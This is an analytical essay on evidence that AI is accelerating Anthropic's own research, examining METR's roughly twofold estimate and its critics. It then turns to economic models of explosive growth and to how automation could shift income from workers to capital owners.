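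Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Toby Ord attributes part of that jump to Mythos's much bigger training run, because bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for this, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast.

Anthropic's earlier figures make Ord's reading plausible. The company estimated its old trend at about 13.6 points a year and put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. At 1.9 times the old pace, scores would rise about 26 points in a year, 12 more than under the old trend. If 5.8 of those points were a one-off gain, the remaining pace would be about 1.5 times the old one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after Mythos Preview, and it scored close to the old trend, which also fits Ord's reading.

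METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord. Compute could grow unevenly while keeping its usual average rate. If a company trained models of the same size for a year and then did one very large run to catch up, its models' scores would jump even though its long-run rate of compute growth hadn't changed.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores are the only part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. According to Rodriguez, METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR's reasoning, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence.

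The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline, falling from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, so that part of its recent progress was catching up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

The arrival of reasoning models could have made METR's baseline low. Epoch AI found that reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11 months into the 19-month baseline. If Anthropic gained 10 points a year before that release and 20 points a year afterwards, its average over the baseline would be about 14 points a year. A later pace of 27 points a year would then be 1.9 times the average, but only 1.35 times the pace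 Anthropic had reached by October 2025.

| Which evidence the estimate uses | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's models, with Mythos treated as a one-off jump | about 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
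| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

All the estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but a full doubling is much less certain. Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations tested whether AI would run short of human work or chips, tried to check the result against public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

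The index covers tasks that a computer can easily check. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's scores, suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones, which would exaggerate their progress. But the index could also miss real progress. Models are getting perfect or near-perfect scores on more of its tests, and Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores have hardly accelerated even as AI has solved famous open problems.

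### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The team had no experiment in which part of Anthropic worked without AI, so it had to weigh other explanations.

METR first ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR thought none of these could explain why it had lasted so long. The timing also fits the explanation that AI was the cause, because the scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. In interviews, researchers said that AI had greatly sped up their work. One described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

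The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR also believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to October 2026, not to the whole year since progress sped up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). With the same share, the factor would be about 1.2 if the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it were 3 times.

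Anthropic's employees report much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

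Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what even a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping AI and having all its technical staff work without AI but do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay called this very unlikely for the models of the time.

Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals could produce a much smaller gain for the company. If labour has a weight of one third in research, 12 times as much labour raises total research effort about 2.3-fold (12^(1/3)). With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier examples, progress speeds up about 1.6-fold, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's estimate. The agreement doesn't confirm either number, because the weight and λ are both guesses.

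The amount of code that engineers merge is a less subjective measure. At Anthropic, it has risen eightfold. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The estimate would be lower if AI writes more lines of code for the same purpose.

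### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that much of this material can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

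Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that an exact account of what is driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable for research methods but less convincing for some broad totals, such as the growth of spending on AI agents. Publishing those totals would help outsiders interpret METR's result without revealing to competitors how to train a better model.

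Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. During this period, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague with no such conflict of interest.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures

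Anthropic also tracks the share of its research that Claude does from start to finish. According to Rodriguez, that share rose from close to zero in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining research is no harder to automate than the part Claude already does.

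The share is also too small to explain METR's result by itself. Even if AI did a quarter of the work instantly, people doing the rest at their old speed would finish only 1.33 times as fast. Most of the benefit must come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR. The models may also be improving quickly at difficult assignments. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

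Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it had not reached this point but was less confident of this than before, because its tests no longer registered further improvement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Using Anthropic's private data, it calculated an acceleration of 1.97, just under the factor of two. It concluded that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

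Anthropic has since changed its position, saying in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish also promised a separate report with the company's own analysis of its progress.

The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents has risen 100-fold. This shows that the company considers the agents worth a large number of chips, but it doesn't measure how much more research they produce. Naam's comparison of tokens with experiments suggests that research output has grown far less than use of the agents. OpenAI is still working towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

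Some of the recent acceleration at AI companies may come from moving chips to AI agents. The agents' share of compute can't keep growing 100-fold, because it can't exceed 100 per cent, so the move would raise the pace of research while it lasts and then stop adding to it.

### Faster research and self-sustaining acceleration

A doubled pace is good evidence that AI speeds up research, but not that each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which an intelligence explosion requires.

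Two hypothetical laboratories each used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index and gained 26 over the past year. One gained 6.5 points every quarter, while the other gained 5, then 6, then 7, then 8. Both roughly doubled their pace, but only the second was still speeding up at the end of the year. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, so it can't distinguish these cases. Anthropic also finishes too few models in a year for benchmark scores to show reliably whether its pace rose within that year.

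Even if the pace rises every quarter, the increase could depend on extra staff and chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its published finding doesn't cover the chips that run experiments and AI agents. Until outsiders know how fast the supply of those chips grew, they can't tell how much of the acceleration would continue if the company stopped expanding.

A feedback loop can speed up research considerably and still be too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at about 15 per cent more research effort for each point of capability. If the true figure were 3 per cent, the loop would be five times too weak. The 26 points gained in a year would still more than double research effort (1.03^26 is about 2.2), provided that Anthropic's index is roughly comparable with Epoch AI's. Naam can therefore accept much of METR's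 result and still believe that the loop is far below the threshold.

METR found some evidence that the acceleration could continue. It saw no strong diminishing returns and no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it saw hints that some growth rates had recently risen again. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived, and it isn't confident in its current assessment. Anthropic redacted the details, so the public can't examine them.

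A laboratory could test the feedback loop more directly by keeping its old models and old training code. It could set up three teams with the same number of people and chips, and measure how long each takes to make training 10 per cent more efficient:

- The first team uses last year's AI and starts from last year's training methods.
- The second uses last year's AI but starts from today's methods, after researchers have already found the easier improvements.
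- The third uses today's AI and starts from today's methods.

Suppose the first team needs six weeks and the second needs nine. Improvements have become harder to find, so the same AI takes 50 per cent longer. If the team with today's AI needs five weeks, better AI has more than made up for the extra difficulty, and progress has sped up without more staff or chips. If it needs seven weeks, today's AI is better than last year's, but not by enough to keep progress from slowing.

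The first team would need people who don't remember how the company improved its methods over the past year. The company would also have to check that the gains carry over to its largest models, and repeat the test with each new generation, because the loop may strengthen or weaken.

The figures that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to disclose would also help, especially if companies published them quarterly. The case for a self-sustaining loop would become much stronger if algorithmic progress kept accelerating while growth in staff and compute slowed. If algorithmic progress slowed too, Anthropic's doubled pace would look more like the result of rapid expansion and a large but temporary gain from AI assistance.

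## Whether faster AI progress would make the economy grow explosively

Even if AI progress becomes self-sustaining inside AI companies, economic growth may not speed up with it. Researchers measure AI progress by benchmark scores and algorithmic efficiency, whereas economic output is measured by what people pay for, including housing, food, electricity and care. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, as it has since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

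This record shows that one technology can improve enormously while the economy keeps growing at the same rate. Computers, electricity and antibiotics may still have contributed to growth, since it might have slowed without them.

### When automation could make growth explode

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion: one in which growth keeps accelerating but output stays finite at every date, and one in which output becomes infinite by some date.

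The milder kind of explosive growth can happen if machines do all the work of producing goods, including more machines. Suppose machines produce goods worth 20 per cent of their own value every year, and people invest a quarter of that in new machines. The stock of machines, and therefore output, grows by 5 per cent a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 10 per cent. Steady technological progress would keep raising the growth rate, because no shortage of workers would hold production back.

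The more extreme kind of explosive growth can happen if AI does all the research. In Jones's equation, output then becomes infinite if β is below 1, which means that discoveries don't become harder too quickly.

An explosion doesn't always require full automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, automating some of them can be enough. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and β is 0.5. Output becomes infinite if 1 per cent better technology raises output by more than 0.5 per cent. (Trammell later found an error in the published proof of this result and supplied a correct one.)

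If the elasticity is below 1, partial automation can't produce an explosion, because the tasks left to people limit total output. Aghion and colleagues connect this with Baumol's cost disease, an effect that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, as it did in farming, its products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. A growing share of spending goes to work that is hard to improve, and the slow progress of that work increasingly determines how fast the whole economy grows.

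The effect can be strong enough to keep growth steady even as automation approaches 100 per cent. In one simulation, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a constant rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, even though they do a shrinking share of the tasks.

Even an AI that could do every task might run into physical limits. Computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient they can become. A superintelligent AI might find ways round some physical obstacles, but any essential process it couldn't improve would limit output however intelligent it became.

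Aghion and colleagues also describe a problem with incentives that could arise if AI does the first step of each innovation and people do the second. If AI makes new products arrive so fast that each one is obsolete almost immediately, companies have little reason to pay for the human step, and innovation slows.

### What unlimited output of some things is worth

A small calculation shows how much the remaining tasks can matter. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output follows the formula

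1/*Y* = *s*/*x* + (1 − *s*)/*z*

Here *Y* is total output, *x* is the output of the tasks that AI improves, and *z* is the output of all other tasks. All three start at 1, and *s* is the initial share of spending on the improved tasks.

Suppose AI makes the output of those tasks unlimited and nothing else changes. The term *s*/*x* falls to zero, so *Y* = 1/(1 − *s*):

- If the tasks account for 2 per cent of spending, total output rises to 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent.
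- If they account for 30 per cent, it rises to 1/0.7, a gain of about 43 per cent.

Most of this gain comes early. If the tasks that account for 30 per cent of spending produce only ten times as much, rather than an unlimited amount, total output already rises by 37 per cent. Those tasks are then so cheap that they account for only 4 per cent of spending, so improving them further adds little.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the general formula. The table shows the factor by which total output increases for different elasticities.

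| Share of spending on tasks with unlimited output | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | about 8,000 |

The 2 per cent row roughly matches the software industry's share of the economy, so if AI made software free and unlimited, the direct gain would be small. For tasks worth most of the economy, the result depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital replaces labour.

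The formula assumes that the people and equipment no longer needed for the automated tasks produce nothing else, so it leaves out an important benefit. If they all moved to the remaining work and were just as productive there, *z* would also rise by 43 per cent in the 30 per cent example, and total output would roughly double (1.43 × 1.43 = 2.04). The real gain would be large but finite, probably between a 43 per cent increase and a doubling, because moving so many people would take years and some would be less productive in their new jobs.

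Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards while cost disease keeps total growth low. For example, official output figures would capture little of the value of medical research that gave people several more decades of healthy life.

### Charles Jones on weak links

Economists call a task that limits total output in this way a weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives research as an example. A computer can do a huge matrix calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones concludes that people would have to automate the vast majority of weak links before growth sped up much. He also warns that the harm could come sooner than the benefits, because damaging one essential link is enough to disrupt everything that depends on it. For example, a criminal could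 use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system.

To estimate how long the benefits would take, Jones and Tonetti first examined past automation. They found that machines' productivity at their tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their later productivity growth.

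They then simulated the future, with automation speeding up both production and research:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 per cent higher than it would have been with steady growth.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

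Whether the last few per cent of tasks can be automated determines the outcome in the very long run, but in the first simulation it makes almost no difference for 75 years. Jones and Tonetti say people might keep doing some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

The historical estimates behind these simulations are shaky. To estimate how quickly industries had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and judge when machines took them over. They themselves call this measurement "heroic". If automation had actually been half as fast as they estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in American business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

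The two simulations also may not cover the range of what AI could do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, whereas versions of Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation give about 10 or 13 per cent. The blog's main objection is that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

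This is a reasonable objection to the dates but not to the mechanism. The computer industry never had machines that could do nearly all its intellectual work, so its history may be a poor guide to an economy that has them. But if AI could do all intellectual work and little physical work, weak links would still matter a great deal.

### Signs of an approaching economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computers would soon make the economy grow explosively. If so, he reasoned, productivity growth should already be accelerating, and owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income. Computers and software should also make up a growing share of the capital stock, and information products a growing share of what people buy.

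Most of these tests gave no sign of an explosion. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that an explosion appeared to be roughly a century away.

More recent figures are similar. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of income in American business rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. At that pace it would reach 100 per cent in about another 150 years. Nordhaus's test of investment in information technology would probably give a stronger result today, because the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. But US growth has not clearly departed from its long-run trend of 2 per cent.

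These tests could miss an explosion until it was well under way. In both simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth can accelerate while capital's share of income stays roughly constant, because automation raises the share and cheaper machines lower it. Annual statistics would also be slow to reflect AI systems that improved greatly within a year.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, makes the best-known low forecast of AI's effect on productivity. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving per task.

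Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of these within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by about 27 per cent. Total costs would fall by less, about 14.4 per cent, because companies also pay for equipment and buildings. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

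Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, more than seven times as much. The result is so sensitive to the inputs because the method only multiplies them together. For example, if AI affected 20 per cent of tasks and cut their cost by 30 per cent, the gain would be 6 per cent over the decade.

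Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early chatbots, and AI has improved greatly since. His estimate is now too low for what AI could do, though it may be closer to what companies have achieved so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, which is closer to Aghion and Bunel's figure than to Acemoglu's.

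Both calculations estimate what companies will save on existing work, and leave out the possibility that AI will speed up the research that improves AI and other technology. Without that feedback loop, neither method could forecast explosive growth, whatever numbers were used, so the results are little evidence about whether it will happen.

### How several feedback loops could combine

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek put those loops into a model of the whole economy. Their 2026 working paper derives the condition for explosive growth, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explain in plainer terms. (Korinek now works for the Anthropic Institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.)

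In their model, AI workers improve chips as well as software, and better chips can run more AI workers. AI also speeds up research in other fields and produces goods and services directly. People can invest the extra income in more chips.

As with Burtsev's competing laboratories, loops that would fade separately can accelerate together. Suppose 1 per cent better software speeds up software research by 0.5 per cent and chip research by 0.4 per cent, while 1 per cent better chips speed up chip research by 0.5 per cent and software research by 0.9 per cent. If only software improved, its loop would have a strength of 0.5, well below the threshold of 1, and the same is true of chips. But improvements also go back and forth between the two. The round trip has a strength of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is equivalent to 0.6 for each of its two steps, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Adding the direct 0.5 gives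 1.1, so together they accelerate. (The simple addition works because the two direct loops are equally strong.)

Davidson and colleagues say the economy as a whole will grow explosively if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, counting both what the AI produces and the better technology that results from its research. Checking this requires knowing labour's share of income, how quickly discoveries get harder in each field of technology, and what share of tasks AI does in each part of the economy.

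With estimates from past research, they calculate that:

- Explosive growth requires AI to take over only 13 per cent of tasks, if it does so equally in every part of the economy.
- Taking over 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate, so the last few percentage points before the threshold matter most.
- Automating a task in chip research brings the economy about ten times as close to the threshold as automating one in ordinary production, because discoveries in chip design have historically become harder much more slowly than in other fields.

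In one rough calculation, AI that did all software research and a small fraction of other work could bring a singularity within six years.

The low threshold of 13 per cent depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1, which rules out weak links. Past automation is a good reason to doubt that assumption. If the elasticity were 1, capital's share of income should have risen about as much as machines' share of tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines' share of tasks in American business rose from 33 to 81 per cent between 1950 and 2023, but capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. Even if the automation estimates, which came from ChatGPT, are far too high, the difference is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 1.

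Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links are important to how AI will affect the economy, but reply that growth could still become explosive if AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough to offset the drag from those it couldn't yet do. They also note that crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee fast growth, since an economy only just above it might take many decades to change much. Their paper is therefore good evidence that studying each loop separately can make an explosion look less likely than it is, but the 13 per cent figure is not a useful estimate of when one would begin.

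The loop in which AI pays for its own chips could also sustain itself without better algorithms. Its strength depends on how much an improvement in AI adds to the economy, and Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence about that.

### AI that is good at improving AI

Faster AI progress could have only a small effect on economic growth if the skills needed for AI research are not the ones the economy needs most. Broad capabilities could then improve steadily while narrow ones accelerated. Suppose three successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 6 and 3 months. If they add 8, 4 and 2 points to a measure of how useful AI is across the economy, that measure rises by 8 points a year throughout, even though AI research is accelerating.

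Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. This could still bring some economic benefits, such as by speeding up the search for new materials. A shortage of suitable training data could hold back broad capabilities. But narrow progress could spread if AI researchers found, for example, a way for models to learn from a few examples while doing a job. A company could then teach an AI unfamiliar work much as it teaches a new employee, and a lack of existing data would matter much less.

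### Slow adoption and sudden gains

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption can only go as fast as people, organisations and laws can change, and it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

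Electricity is their main precedent. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that American factories didn't finish switching to electric power until the 1940s. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit by itself. The large gains came when companies redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

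AI may spread faster than electricity did, because companies can use it over existing networks and new firms can organise around it from the start. AI could also help redesign businesses, but it can't easily shorten medical trials or planning disputes. Slow adoption is less of an obstacle inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately. The research loop could therefore speed up well before most industries did, though AI companies would still need revenue from customers to pay for their chips.

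In a November 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that a technology has little effect on an industry until it becomes useful enough to be worth adopting, and that productivity then rises very quickly for a short time. He cites studies that found this pattern when firms adopted electricity and computer-controlled machines. Smith sees no reason to expect output to rise steadily, even if AI improves at a steady rate.

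The effect on total growth would depend on how many industries crossed the threshold at the same time. Suppose the economy has 100 industries of equal size, and AI doubles an industry's output in the year it becomes worth adopting. If one industry crosses the threshold each year, AI adds about 1 percentage point to annual growth. If ten do, it adds about 10 points until all 100 have adopted it.

An intelligence explosion could bring many of those thresholds close together, producing a few years of extraordinary growth. Each industry's gain would happen only once, so growth would slow unless further improvements in AI set off new bursts. Weak links would also make the total smaller than this simple addition suggests, because an economy with ten times as much legal advice and entertainment would still need land for houses.

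## How rapid automation could widen inequality

An economy can grow quickly while most people gain little. Most people live mainly on wages, and automation shifts some of that income to the owners of machines, software and companies.

### How income moves from workers to owners

Suppose a firm has yearly sales of $1 million. It pays $600,000 to its staff and the other $400,000 to the owners of its shares, buildings and equipment. The firm then rents AI for $50,000 a year to do the work of staff who earned $200,000.

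1. The wage bill falls to $400,000. The AI supplier receives $50,000, and the firm's owners gain $150,000.
2. If rival firms rent the same AI, competition lowers prices and part of the $150,000 goes to customers.
3. The staff who lost their jobs look for new ones, which holds down pay in the occupations they move into.
4. Owners and customers spend their gains, and some of that spending creates new work for people.

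If the former staff find jobs that pay $120,000 in total, they lose $80,000 a year. Before prices fall, the owners could cover the whole loss and still be $70,000 better off, but nothing in the market obliges them to. For this reason, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that such progress can leave workers worse off even when total income rises.

Across a whole economy, the split between wages and capital income depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. If capital per worker rises by a factor *k*, then

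capital share ÷ labour share = (old capital share ÷ old labour share) × *k*^((σ−1)/σ)

Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts the top of the historical range for capital's share of income in rich countries at 40 per cent. If capital's share starts there and capital per worker rises tenfold, the new share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With σ = 1.5, the ratio of capital income to labour income becomes (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 10^(1/3), or about 1.44, so capital's share rises to 59 per cent. With σ = 0.7, the ratio falls to about 0.25 and capital's share to 20 per cent.

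| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share afterwards | Average wage, compared with before | Total capital income, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20% | 2.6 times | 0.98 times |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 59% | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| Unlimited (machines replace people perfectly) | 87% | unchanged | 10 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.7, machines are of little use without people to run them. When capital grows tenfold, owners compete for the same workers and bid up wages, so the owners' total income falls slightly. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that the American economy has worked roughly like this.

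Full automation would resemble the bottom rows, because a new robot or AI system would no longer need a worker. Wages don't fall even in those rows, because the formula only adds capital. It leaves out the loss of particular jobs, which is what hurt the staff in the first example.

### Wages when AI can do every job

Wages need not fall to zero even if AI can do everything people do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reasons that running AI uses up computing power that could do something else, so a person who does the same work is worth the computing power saved. If AI needs $15 of compute to do an hour of bookkeeping, a bookkeeper can earn up to $15 an hour. (Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.)

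In the basic model, the $15 stays the same however much computing power the economy builds, so nearly all further growth goes to the owners of compute and labour's share of income approaches zero. In a second version, where AI also does scientific research, better technology would keep raising wages, but output would grow faster than wages.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away this is. A human brain does perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and all the world's computers together do about 10²¹. Eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of those computers. If the computers' total doubled every seven months, as the stock of AI computing power has since 2022, it would match that of the brains in about 10 to 13 years. The estimate could be much too short or much too long, since AI may need much more or much less computing power than a brain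 to do the same job.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AI. If they did, some of them would be better off leaving to produce things together in the old way. This result is about total wages, so some workers can still lose badly while others gain. The proof also assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If people had to outbid data centres for land and energy, they might not be able to go back to the old way of producing.

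### Who would own the machines

A rising capital share would make incomes less equal because ownership of capital is very concentrated. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income in the United States and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

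The capital that gains most from automation is even less equally distributed. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which aren't used to produce AI or robots. Most people can't invest in private companies, which have grown from 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 per cent.

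Trammell and Patel then apply the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when more capital meant lower returns and higher wages, but will be right once capital no longer needs workers.

Faster growth would greatly speed up this process. An investor who saves 90 per cent of the return on a fortune will pull ahead of one who starts with the same amount but saves 50 per cent. If both earn 5 per cent a year, the first is 1.8 times as rich after 30 years. If both earn 50 per cent a year, the first is 86 times as rich.

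Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not approach 100 per cent. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.5, capital per worker would have to rise more than 3 million-fold before capital owners received 99 per cent of income. People would stop investing long before that if returns fell too low. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware may lose 30 per cent of its value every year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. If savers want a 3 per cent return on top of that loss, the hardware must earn 33 per cent a year, however much of it already exists.

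Albrecht is right that easy substitution doesn't by itself reduce labour's earnings to almost nothing. But obsolescence limits the number of machines less than Albrecht's argument suggests, because hardware loses value mainly when new hardware does the same work more cheaply. If $100 of chips earn $33 over a year and fall in value to $70, their owner ends the year with $103. That buys 47 per cent more computing power than the original $100 did, so people face much more competition from machines even though the owner is only 3 per cent richer.

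Trammell and Patel consider taxing capital almost the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, a 20 per cent tax on returns means investments must earn 6.25 per cent before tax. Companies then build less equipment, and wages fall. This loss is serious while workers still need the equipment. If machines can replace people perfectly, the amount of capital doesn't affect wages, though less capital still leaves less income to share out.

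High returns would make such a tax harder to collect. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors put all new money into a low-tax country, they would hold twice as much there as in a high-tax one after about a decade with returns of 5 per cent, but within a year with returns of 100 per cent.

### Cheaper goods and human-made ones

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would matter much. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that if robots can do every job, they can also meet everyone's material needs. He also finds it implausible that such powerful AI would remain under human control and subject to today's property laws.

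Lower prices would help people who still have an income. If a household spends $20,000 of its $50,000 budget on things that become 80 per cent cheaper, it saves $16,000. Rising prices for scarce things could cancel the gain. If the household's rent doubled from $15,000, it would lose nearly all of its savings. Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich would bid up the price of ordinary houses, though land in general could become more valuable. Lower prices would do little for people with no wages or capital unless someone gave them an income.

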